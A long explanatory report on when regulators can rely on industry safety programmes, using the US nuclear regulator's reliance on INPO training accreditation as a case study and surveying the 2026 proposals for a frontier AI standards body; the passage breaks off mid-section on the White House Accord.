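# When a regulator can rely on an industry consortium to verify safety: lessons for frontier AI

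## What it means for a regulator to rely on an industry safety programme

Governments often leave some safety checks to private bodies. US federal agencies use private inspectors and laboratories to assess imported food, children's products and medical devices, and several hazardous industries run their own review programmes. An industry safety programme consists of the standards and reviews that an association of regulated firms applies to its members. A regulator relies on such a programme when it accepts the programme's findings in place of some of its own checks but remains legally responsible for the result.

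Frontier developers, the companies that train today's most capable AI models, are now taking up the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The body is modelled on the self-regulator of US brokers and investment firms, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

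Regulators turn to industry because they are short of knowledge, people and time. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the details an AI regulator would need, such as those on training data and safety evaluations, are either trade secrets or insiders' know-how. Government rules on hiring and pay also make it hard to recruit anyone who could interpret them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made a similar point to a House committee in July 2026, saying that people who can test models would easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He was discussing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation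 and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, which is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, and a little over one-sixth according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The speed of AI development makes the shortage worse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. But the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises other agencies on procedure, states in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2013) that agencies that use private checkers generally do not or cannot delegate their authority, and that they remain ultimately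 responsible for achieving the regulation's goals.

### The four parties

Four parties take part. The firm runs the hazardous activity and checks itself first. The industry body reviews its member firms against a common standard, which the members usually helped to write. The external auditor examines one firm's safety controls and reports whether they work. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors test a developer's own safety claims as well as its compliance with standards, with access to training processes, governance records and other non-public material. The regulator inspects firms and, once it relies on anyone else's findings, must also examine the industry body and the auditors.

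Member firms fund the industry body, and the firm under examination normally pays its auditor. Only the regulator usually has a budget that does not depend on the firms' goodwill, though some regulators rely on industry fees. Brundage and colleagues propose adding a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This would spare the regulator some work but also give it another body to oversee.

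### Five degrees of reliance

Reliance comes in degrees. The examples for the two lightest degrees below are hypothetical; the others are real arrangements in the United States.

| Degree of reliance | What the regulator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Findings as information | Reads the programme's reports and makes up its own mind | An agency reads an industry review before it decides what to ask a firm |
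| Fewer inspections | Keeps its own checks but makes them less often for members in good standing | An agency visits well-reviewed plants every third year instead of every year |
| One way to meet a rule | Accepts the programme as proof of compliance, and leaves firms free to prove it otherwise | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts training accreditation from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's own safety body |
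| Deemed compliance | Applies a law under which a private body's approval counts as compliance | The 1965 Medicare law counted hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation as meeting federal standards |
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | Supervises an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) governs brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission |

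*Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) distinguishes weak from strong harnessing, which helps in reading this scale. In weak harnessing, private checking complements the government's work, but the regime could do without it. An example is the Environmental Protection Agency's policy of reducing penalties for violations that firms discover through their own audits. In strong harnessing, the private function substitutes for a public one, and the regime stops working if the private part fails. Using findings as information is clearly weak harnessing, and the last three rows of the table are strong. Less frequent inspection is harder to place. A regulator that goes from yearly visits to one every three years still has its own picture of each plant, but if it visits only every fifteen years, it has in effect handed the job over.

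Adopting an industry's written standard is different from relying on its safety programme, and far more common. McAllister reports that by 2013, federal regulations had incorporated more than 9,500 private standards by reference. An agency that adopts a standard can still send its own inspectors to check whether firms comply.

A regulator can rely more heavily on an industry body without having less control over it. When the Administrative Conference of the United States considered self-regulatory organisations (SROs) in 1994, it wanted the supervising agency to have the power to enforce the rules itself, to review every relevant rule and enforcement action of the SRO, and to amend or repeal the SRO's rules. An agency with those powers has more control over an SRO than an agency that merely receives reports has over a voluntary club. How much checking a regulator gives up is therefore a separate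 question from how much power it keeps over the body that takes it on.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to make AI developers protect their systems from theft and misuse, ranging from government-enforced standards, through certification by an industry consortium, to self-regulation. It rates the security that each would achieve as high for the government regime, medium-low for industry certification and low for self-regulation. These ratings are judgements based on seven compliance regimes and interviews, and the researchers say that public data on security performance were too thin to show which regimes work best. The ratings also assume that industry certification is voluntary, with weak incentives to join. If a regulator accepted the certificate as one way to meet a binding rule, that assumption would no longer hold and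 the rating for industry certification would probably change.

### Three kinds of private checker

Arguments about private checking tend to run together three arrangements in which the checker has quite different reasons to be strict or lenient.

A consortium is an organisation that competing firms set up and fund, and its members review one another. They have reason to want strict reviews, because a disaster at one firm can bring public anger and new regulation on all of them. But they may also go easy on a firm that could supply their own reviewers next year. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, shows that leniency can prevail. McAllister found that thousands of companies took part through 55 national associations, and that in twenty-five years the associations had rarely if ever revoked a company's status.

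An auditor hired by a single firm has no obligations to that firm's competitors, but it has a commercial interest in keeping its client. The leading AI developers have been promoting outside evaluators but, as the Associated Press observes, can also limit their access or stop using them. The usual remedies address this commercial relationship. The Administrative Conference of the United States suggests that agencies require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and require firms to change assessors after a set number of assessments. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contract terms, to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

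In the remaining arrangement, the firm's own employees do the checking. In US aviation, for example, an aircraft maker's employees carry out some certification work on the regulator's behalf. They know the design better than any visiting inspector will, but the company they are supposed to judge decides their pay and promotion.

Evidence about peer review within a consortium only partly applies to inspectors hired by the firms they inspect, and the reverse is also true. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that industry consortia have been key to better safety in aviation and nuclear power. This supports peer review in industries where firms share the consequences of an accident, but it is very weak evidence about whether an auditor hired by a developer will report bad news. McAllister's study of eight federal programmes covers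 outside inspectors and laboratories, which the regulated firms generally hire and pay. Its lessons about accrediting competent inspectors should also apply to a consortium's reviewers, but its lessons about firms choosing their own inspector mostly will not, because a consortium member cannot choose its reviewer. A firm can still avoid review by leaving the consortium or never joining, so a good record among established members is no guide to firms that stay outside. *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

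### The two errors

A regulator can go wrong by relying on a bad programme or by duplicating a good one.

If the programme is bad, unsafe firms pass with the regulator's endorsement. Because the regulator sends its inspectors elsewhere, the programme's failure may come to light only through an accident. Meanwhile, the agency's staff lose skills they no longer use. Thomas argues that some of the harms at stake in AI would be irreversible and largely beyond compensation. If so, it would be unacceptable to rely on accidents to reveal careless reviews.

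If a regulator duplicates a good industry programme, its inspectors spend their time confirming what competent reviewers have already found instead of inspecting riskier firms. Firms pay for two sets of checks, and they lose a reason to join the programme if membership doesn't reduce the regulator's checks. In nuclear power, the regulator's check might even be the weaker one. According to Camacho, the chair of the NRC told an interviewer that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

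An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a programme covers 100 plants, ten of which have a serious deficiency, and never raises a false alarm. If it misses 20 per cent of the deficient plants, it passes 92 plants, two of them deficient. A regulator that reinspected all 92 and overlooked nothing would find, on average, one deficient plant in every 46 inspections. If the programme misses 80 per cent, it passes 98 plants, eight of them deficient, and the regulator would find one in about every twelve inspections.

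Whether 46 inspections are too many depends on how much harm a deficiency can cause. They are probably too many for a toaster, but may be well worth doing for a reactor or an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Administrative Conference of the United States therefore recommends matching the rigour and independence of private checking to the risk from non-compliance, rather than using one level for every programme.

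People also notice duplication sooner than misplaced reliance, because duplication appears in the budget every year and firms complain about it. Misplaced reliance looks like a saving until something goes wrong, so an agency under financial pressure will drift towards it. The Conference recognised this danger in its 1994 recommendation on SROs, which would count lower enforcement costs as a benefit only where they do not weaken enforcement.

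### Why the regulator needs checks of its own

All of this depends on the programme's miss rate, which the regulator cannot work out from the programme's own reports. A run of clean reviews could mean that the firms are safe or that the reviewers are overlooking problems. To tell which, someone independent has to re-examine firms that passed. Without that second review, the regulator may be right to trust the programme, but it has no way of finding out.

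Michael's *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations*, a legal study of programmes that leave many compliance decisions to the regulated firms, likewise concludes that they are feasible only if, among other conditions, the agency monitors them closely and keeps some traditional surveillance and direct enforcement of its own. The Administrative Conference of the United States calls such oversight a duty, and suggests that an agency might audit a certain number of private assessments each year or buy regulated products off the shelf and test them.

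A regulator that turns to industry because it lacks experts still needs experts to check industry's work. Thomas raises this objection to proposals for government to license private AI auditors. To know whether the auditors' results are valid, the government's experts would have to develop and run their own tests, which would repeat the audit. He proposes either having a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) do the auditing or setting requirements about process, which are easier to verify.

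The objection is strong against a complete second review but much weaker against a sample. If the regulator in the example above reinspected ten randomly chosen plants that had passed, it would find at least one missed deficiency about 59 per cent of the time under the bad programme and 21 per cent under the good one. This is far from proof, but it gives the regulator new evidence at roughly a tenth of the cost of inspecting every plant. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen firms, too few to sample in this way, so a regulator would have to sample controls, models and incidents within each firm. Either way, it needs some people who can do the checks. When the Conference surveyed agencies' experience with SROs, one of the elements it typically found in effective programmes was enough expertise to audit the private body. Every programme that agencies had ended or never put into effect lacked at least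 one of those elements.

By this measure, the United States does not yet have reliance in frontier AI, because a regulator must do its own checking before it can hand some of it over. Transformer notes that AI companies have no legal obligation to listen to CAISI. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the voluntary safety pact it asked companies to join in September 2026. The three developers plan to launch their standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

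A regulator that wants to rely on an industry programme works in roughly this order. It first judges whether the programme is fit to rely on and finds out how much the law lets it delegate, since it can't use even a good programme if it may not lawfully accept the findings. It then deals with the reviewers' conflicts of interest and sets standards precise enough for two inspectors to reach the same verdict. Only then can it plan its own inspections, because inspectors need definite standards to test against. It should also decide in advance which failures would make it withdraw its reliance, and keep the staff and powers to take over the checking again.

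## How the US nuclear regulator relies on industry training accreditation

The NRC took most of these steps when it began relying on INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, to check how plants train their staff, but it took them out of order. It endorsed INPO's programme and tried it out before settling what the law allowed, and it lost in court as a result. Despite that loss, the arrangement is still in force.

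### From Three Mile Island to a two-year trial

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing cooling water. The operators misread their instruments, believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that inadequate training had contributed significantly to the risks of nuclear plants and recommended accredited training institutions for operators and supervisors. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year to hold plants to standards above the legal minimum.

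Congress then directed the NRC to issue regulations "or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on the training of plant personnel. Section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which took effect in January 1983, gave the agency twelve months to do so. By then INPO was already working on accreditation. Its accrediting board first met in August 1983 and accredited five training programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant, according to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a staff history of the training rule.

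The NRC's staff proposed a rule in February 1984, a month after the deadline. Each utility would work out what its employees had to be able to do and train them accordingly, and the NRC would judge whether the programme was suitable and effective. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's retiring president, told the commissioners that going ahead would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". Other industry representatives argued that utilities would settle for the NRC's minimum instead of aiming for INPO's higher standard, so a rule could make plants less safe. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, drew the opposite conclusion from the industry's lobbying, writing in a related dispute over how much experience each shift needed that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

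The Commission adopted much of the industry's position. An industry committee pledged that every plant fuelled before 1985 would get ten key training programmes ready for accreditation. In return, the Commission issued a policy statement in March 1985 endorsing INPO's accreditation and promising to make no new training rules for two years if the industry kept its pledge. INPO's next president, Zack Pate, set tight deadlines and said that INPO would publicly identify utilities that missed them. By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites.

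The NRC used the two years to test INPO's reviewers as well as the plants. Its observers accompanied INPO teams to see whether they were thorough, and sat in on meetings of the accrediting board. NRC staff also wrote their own review criteria and applied them to programmes that INPO had already accredited. They audited eight utilities this way, which the NRC said was to evaluate how thorough INPO's procedures were. Staff also looked at inspection reports, operators' examination results and plant events for both accredited and unaccredited programmes.

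These audits were validation inspections, in which the regulator re-examined programmes that had passed. The comparison with unaccredited programmes was also valuable, because it could only be made while some plants still lacked accreditation. The conclusion quoted in the staff history is mild. It states that the industry was making progress in improving training, but not how many serious deficiencies the auditors found that INPO had missed. In November 1988 the Commission nevertheless declared the programme effective and reissued its policy statement with minor changes.

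### The court ruling and the training rule

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had wanted binding rules all along. Its first lawsuit failed because it came too late to challenge the 1985 statement and too early to challenge the NRC's refusal to start a rulemaking. The group sued again within 60 days of the 1988 statement and won in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1990). The NRC had argued that this suit was also late because the agency had made its real decision in 1985. The judges disagreed because the Commission had called that decision temporary and, by reconsidering it after the trial period, had opened it to challenge again.

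The case depended on the phrase "establish ... instructional requirements" in section 306. Congress had allowed the NRC to do this through either regulations or "regulatory guidance", and the judges accepted that guidance might mean mere advice. But either form had to establish requirements, which people must obey. The NRC replied that its policy statement, backed by vigorous oversight, amounted to a requirement in practice. However, its lawyer had to concede that the NRC could not act against a plant simply for ignoring the statement. It would have to show that the plant was unsafe under some other rule. The D.C. Circuit held that calling the statement a requirement would "mock the word", even if every plant complied voluntarily.

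The NRC and the industry also repeated their warning that binding rules would stifle self-regulation. The court declined to weigh that argument and told them to take it to Congress. When the full court refused to rehear the case, Judge Stephen Williams, joined by three colleagues, said that the NRC could probably write regulations that kept most of the flexibility it wanted.

In April 1991, NRC staff drafted a detailed training rule, which the commissioners unanimously rejected as "highly prescriptive" and likely to disrupt successful programmes. They told the staff to write a rule that required a general method of developing training and covered the same jobs as INPO's accreditation. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.120, appeared in April 1993. It requires plants to establish and maintain systematic training for nine groups of workers, including shift supervisors, electricians, chemistry technicians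 and engineers. When the Commission proposed the rule, it stated that accredited programmes would comply and would not have to change.

Public Citizen had therefore won a binding rule that required nothing new of an accredited plant. But the rule lets the NRC take action against a plant for inadequate training in itself, and the NRC can hold a plant to it even if INPO's accreditation lapses or loses its value. The public also gained access to INPO's accreditation criteria, which its academy supplied for the NRC's public document room. The rule had little effect on inspection. NRC staff considered inspecting training routinely but decided to continue inspecting only when there was reason to suspect a problem.

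### The systems approach to training

The rule requires the systems approach to training, a method the NRC took from the Department of Defense. It means basing training on an analysis of the job and revising it according to how people then perform. The regulations define its five elements, illustrated here with an invented example of a mechanic who rebuilds valves.

1. The plant systematically analyses the job. It lists the mechanic's tasks and selects those that need training, among them rebuilding a leaking valve.
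2. It derives learning objectives from that analysis. The mechanic must be able to rebuild the valve from the written procedure, within set tolerances and without help.
3. It designs and delivers training to meet those objectives, perhaps a lesson on how valves fail followed by practice on a spare one.
4. It tests whether trainees have mastered the objectives. An instructor watches each of them rebuild a valve and marks the result against a checklist.
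5. It evaluates and revises the training according to how trained people perform on the job. If rebuilt valves keep leaking, the plant changes the course.

The definition doesn't specify what a mechanic has to know, so the NRC needs no national curriculum and the same definition fits plants with different equipment. An INPO evaluator and an NRC inspector can also each check training against it by picking a task and tracing it from the job analysis to the test.

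But a plant can complete every step and still train people badly. If its analysts leave out a rare emergency because nobody at the plant has ever faced one, the objectives, lessons and tests will all match the analysis and omit the emergency too. The fifth element is supposed to catch such mistakes, but day-to-day performance won't reveal missing skills that nobody has needed yet. A regulator that relies on a review of the training process therefore also needs some independent check on what people can do.

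### An accreditation cycle

Accreditation begins with the plant evaluating its own training. Its staff compare each training programme with INPO's criteria, correct the weaknesses they find and write a report. *Accreditation*, an early article on the process, says INPO takes part even at this stage, to bring in an objective view and ensure adequate documentation. This help probably improves the training, but INPO's evaluators may later judge work that their colleagues advised on.

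A team from INPO then examines the programme. According to an early briefing recorded by the NRC, INPO chose a team manager and recruited evaluators from other utilities. Before the visit, the evaluators read the relevant parts of the plant's report and its event reports from the previous six months. At the plant, the team worked from INPO's guidelines, the plant's task sheets and its training material.

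A separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, makes the accreditation decisions. It can grant or renew accreditation, defer a first accreditation, put a programme on probation for a set period or withdraw its accreditation. In its contribution to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), INPO describes the board as independent and says that former NRC executives take part. Each programme's accreditation comes up for renewal every six years, and INPO monitors the plant's corrective work in the meantime.

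In July 2023 INPO changed how it gathers the evidence, replacing the dedicated team visit with more site visits and continuous monitoring, followed by a readiness review before the board meets. *Coordination Meeting on Training–Related Issues* (Miller, 2023), an NRC summary of that year's meeting with INPO, reports INPO's assurance that every part of the old process would still take place over the accreditation cycle. USA Inc., an alliance of plant operators, had described the preparations as an effort to "simplify, streamline and eliminate low-value aspects of accreditation". Both accounts may be right. Even so, this sort of change is a risk for a regulator that relies on a programme, because evidence that the old method worked is weaker evidence that the new one does.

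According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026), the current edition of Inspection Procedure 41500, INPO's board has not yet used its heaviest sanction, withdrawing a programme's accreditation, except at plants that were closing for good. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has a similar record. But INPO's board can put programmes on probation, and if a plant fixes its training during that time, the board has no reason to withdraw accreditation. To judge whether the lack of withdrawals reflects successful repair or reluctance to punish, one would need to know how often the board uses probation, how long it lasts, and what state the programmes were in when it ended.

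### What the NRC still checks

The NRC and INPO divide the work under a memorandum of agreement that was last revised in December 2022 and is not enforceable. The NRC does not require accreditation, but recognises it as a way to meet its training rule and so expects to carry out fewer evaluations and inspections. It reviews changes to INPO's accreditation criteria and guidelines, and holds an annual meeting with INPO that the public can watch. The NRC scheduled the 2026 meeting for 26 August.

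Under the agreement, the NRC does not issue documents that duplicate INPO's training documents. Under a separate NRC procedure, inspectors should not cite INPO's findings in their reports unless a problem is so serious that they have no reasonable alternative. If they think a problem found by INPO needs following up, they must evaluate it themselves and record it as an NRC issue. This keeps INPO's evaluators from becoming government informants, which would make plant staff less frank with them. It also requires the NRC to form its own view before it acts.

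NRC staff observe nearly all accrediting board meetings but few of the INPO team visits that gather evidence at plants. They attended 19 of 20 board meetings between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023). The same report lists only one team visit that they observed in 2022, at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, and the arrangement provides for only one a year. INPO made 22 such visits between May 2021 and May 2022, according to Miller, so the NRC sees roughly one in twenty. Observers at a board meeting can tell whether members ask hard questions about a team's report, but they would need to have been at the plant to tell whether the report left something out.

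Inspection Procedure 41500 governs the NRC's own inspections of training. The version in force since January 2026 sets out how the agency responds to different signs of trouble.

| What happens | How the NRC responds |
|---|---|
| The board puts a programme on probation | Staff read INPO's report and discuss it with the plant. They take further action only if the problem matters for safety |
| The board withdraws accreditation | The plant must explain how it still complies with the rule. The NRC draws up an inspection plan and reviews it at least yearly until the plant regains accreditation |
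| Poor training contributes to other performance problems | Inspectors examine training as part of a supplemental inspection |
| Someone alleges that training is deficient | The NRC's regional administrator can authorise an inspection |

The NRC responds to probation with restraint because INPO accredits programmes to a standard of excellence, and a programme can fall short of that standard without breaking the law. Probation can therefore give the NRC an early warning, if the NRC can see the problem while the plant is still compliant. The NRC has become more flexible in responding to withdrawal of accreditation. Under earlier guidance, it would inspect immediately if the cause was a breakdown in the training process or a problem significant for safety. The 2026 version lets the plant first propose how it will comply. The NRC still expects to inspect, but it allows for problems so minor that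 its staff need do nothing more.

The strongest check is the NRC's own licensing of reactor operators, which does not involve INPO. Nobody may operate a reactor's controls without an NRC licence. Plants may draft the licensing examination, but the NRC reviews the draft, administers every operating test and decides who gets a licence. It also inspects the periodic retraining and testing of licensed operators, and these inspections stay on schedule when a plant's accreditation is on probation. The NRC reported more than 500 of them in the year to May 2023. If INPO accredited a poor operator training programme, its graduates would presumably begin to fail the licensing examination.

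This safeguard covers only part of what INPO accredits. Mechanics, electricians and chemistry technicians do not take an NRC licensing examination, so for them the agency depends much more on accreditation and on spotting mistakes in the plant. The NRC has also changed the examination itself. In March 2022 it introduced new standards that dropped a separate examination in reactor fundamentals and tested the subject at the time of licensing instead. After a staff member dissented through the agency's formal procedure, the NRC extended its review of the change to look at how well applicants and operators knew the fundamentals, according to its *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024).

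The NRC also keeps guidance for reviewing training programmes directly, and it is now updating that guidance for new kinds of reactor. When the NRC published the draft *Training Review Criteria and Procedures* in July 2026, INPO had not developed an accreditation programme for these advanced reactors. According to the draft, NRC staff would have to review and approve such a programme before a plant could use it to show compliance. The NRC has relied on INPO for four decades at large conventional reactors, but that reliance does not extend to designs that INPO's reviewers have never evaluated. Until the NRC approves a programme for advanced reactors, its staff will have to review training there themselves.

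### Why plants obey INPO

Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Members' dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives make up its board of directors. Members also lend it employees, who make up about a third of its technical staff. INPO evaluates its members about every two years, and they treat many of its recommendations as mandatory, although it can't fine a utility or close a plant.

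The best-known explanation is political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief after Three Mile Island that a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees describes how INPO used this shared interest to put pressure on individual executives. At a yearly meeting of chief executives, INPO's president showed the whole room every plant's name and evaluation score. Even executives with little interest in maintenance did not want their peers to see them near the bottom of the list.

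Utilities also have a financial reason to act on INPO's findings. Members of the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, have authorised INPO to give it their evaluation reports, and INPO says the results affect their insurance rates. If a utility still refuses to act, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally have its INPO membership suspended. INPO also undertakes to make sure the NRC hears of any violation of federal rules it discovers that the utility has not reported.

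Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, tests this explanation. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years and got little response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then pressed much harder. Pate wrote to the company's directors, blaming its management and calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry, and executives from other utilities examined the company's recovery plans. The company's two most senior executives left in 1988.

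INPO had recognised the trouble before the shutdown, but for years its criticism stayed private and did not work. In 1987 the NRC ordered the shutdown, which INPO had no power to do. INPO then helped to bring about a change of management that the NRC might have found hard to demand. Rees therefore treats the NRC as an essential part of INPO's authority. On this account, peer pressure works partly because members want to avoid NRC enforcement, and a regulator that gave up its own enforcement would weaken the industry body as well.

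### Davis-Besse and the limits of the record

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. Both the NRC and INPO had sent people to the plant during those years, and neither had prevented the damage.

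The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC should have identified the corrosion. NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the vessel lid and clogging air filters but did not recognise what these signs could mean. The NRC regarded the plant's owner as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind.

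The main failures at Davis-Besse were in maintenance, inspection and management, so the case is weak evidence about training accreditation. It is more useful for judging how much safety a second reviewer adds. If two independent reviewers each missed 20 per cent of serious problems, only 4 per cent would get past both. But reviewers will tend to miss the same problems if both regard the plant as well run, or if neither knows that rust-coloured deposits can signal a dissolving reactor lid. The second review then adds much less than it would if the two were independent. A regulator that treats an industry body's good opinion as a reason to look less closely makes such shared mistakes more likely.

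Outsiders have trouble finding out how often this happens, because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential and a federal appeals court has allowed the NRC to withhold those it receives. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That is plausible, and frankness is probably one reason its evaluators learn things that government inspectors don't. But confidentiality also prevents independent researchers from checking whether plants with good INPO scores later had fewer accidents, or whether INPO's evaluators passed plants that later got into trouble.

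The NRC's public figures on training offer limited reassurance. From 2018 to 2022 its inspectors recorded 1,912 findings at operating reactors and attributed 35 of them, or just under 2 per cent, to training. The NRC rated all 35 as having very low safety significance. However, inspectors attribute a finding to training when they judge that training contributed to a problem they have already found, so the count leaves out training weaknesses that have not yet caused a problem. The agency also treats continued accreditation as part of its evidence that training is adequate, as it did in its *2001 2002 annual training report*, but that part of the evidence can't show whether accreditation itself works.

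US plants have improved greatly since 1979. INPO reports that the typical US reactor now produces more than 93 per cent of its maximum possible output, and that workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near their all-time lows. There have been setbacks, such as a rise in emergency reactor shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO's evaluations, training standards and sharing of lessons very likely contributed something to this record, and Rees's case study shows in detail how they could have changed what managers did.

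It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because other changes overlapped with INPO's growth. After Three Mile Island the NRC also tightened its rules, plants acquired better control rooms and simulators, and operators gained decades of experience. Every US operator joined INPO, so there is no group of similar US plants outside it to compare with its members. For training, the NRC briefly had such a comparison during the trial of 1985 to 1987, when some programmes had accreditation and others did not, but by 2023 every operating plant had accreditation.

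## The industry safety programmes for frontier AI in 2026

INPO developed alongside a regulator that could shut down a nuclear plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. Frontier developers face no federal regulator with comparable powers, and their nearest equivalent to INPO is still a plan. By early December 2026, one industry forum was operating and six companies had made voluntary promises to the White House, with dates attached. Almost everything else that a regulator might rely on was still a proposal, as were most of the regulators.

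### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks, and to build a public library of solutions to support industry standards. The Forum now describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit with three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping companies share information with governments and others.

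None of these tasks requires the Forum to judge a member. INPO scores every plant, but the Forum's mandates include no company assessments that a regulator could accept or dispute, and no penalty for a company that ignores the Forum's advice. A regulator could still learn from the Forum's guidance or copy parts of it into a rule, but someone other than the Forum would have to check whether each company complied.

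### From the Hassabis essay to SAFA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Companies would submit each model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. It would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved effective, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

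Hassabis based his proposal on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers. Industry would fund the new body, independent technical experts would review the AI models, and the federal government would oversee it. The White House was already considering something similar. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal, revealed that month that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

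Both plans responded to events in June, when the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to one of its models at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a standing body could treat them more predictably. But the Treasury plan did not specify who would fund it, which tests the regulator would require or what the Securities and Exchange Commission would do.

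The Council on Foreign Relations' three contributors thought the FINRA model reasonable but listed problems that brokerage regulation never had to solve. Each company now decides whether outside evaluators can see its frontier models, and grants access under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time. A body with guaranteed access to every leading developer's unreleased models would become a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive for national security. It would also have to rely on testing methods that scientists have not yet settled.

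The plan for federal oversight then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

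The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight, as The Information reported on 24 September. They tentatively call their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out the safety commitments they have already made;
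- certifying independent auditors.

The last task resembles the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed, but they wanted the government to approve that body's standards, whereas nobody outside the industry would have to approve SAFA's.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to do all the testing and wanted to supplement its work, but 李 reports that they had not settled how to divide it. Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the threshold at which a model needs evaluation, and the group expected Meta and many open-source developers to be left out of the first round. Some people in the industry feared that the threshold would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing it. Stan found no account of what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

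SAFA had not publicly launched by 6 December 2026, and its founders were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027. Early reports draw on the same article in The Information but conflict about how far the founders had got. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies were already approaching Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive. 李 lists Krishnan among several candidates and cautions that the companies had not yet contacted some of them. So far, a regulator would have only a provisional name, a list of functions and a shortlist of candidates to assess.

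Hassabis has stopped running Google's AI work and become Google DeepMind's chair. He says he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a joint regulator, both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI signed it too, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. ("Super intelligence" is the term President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.)

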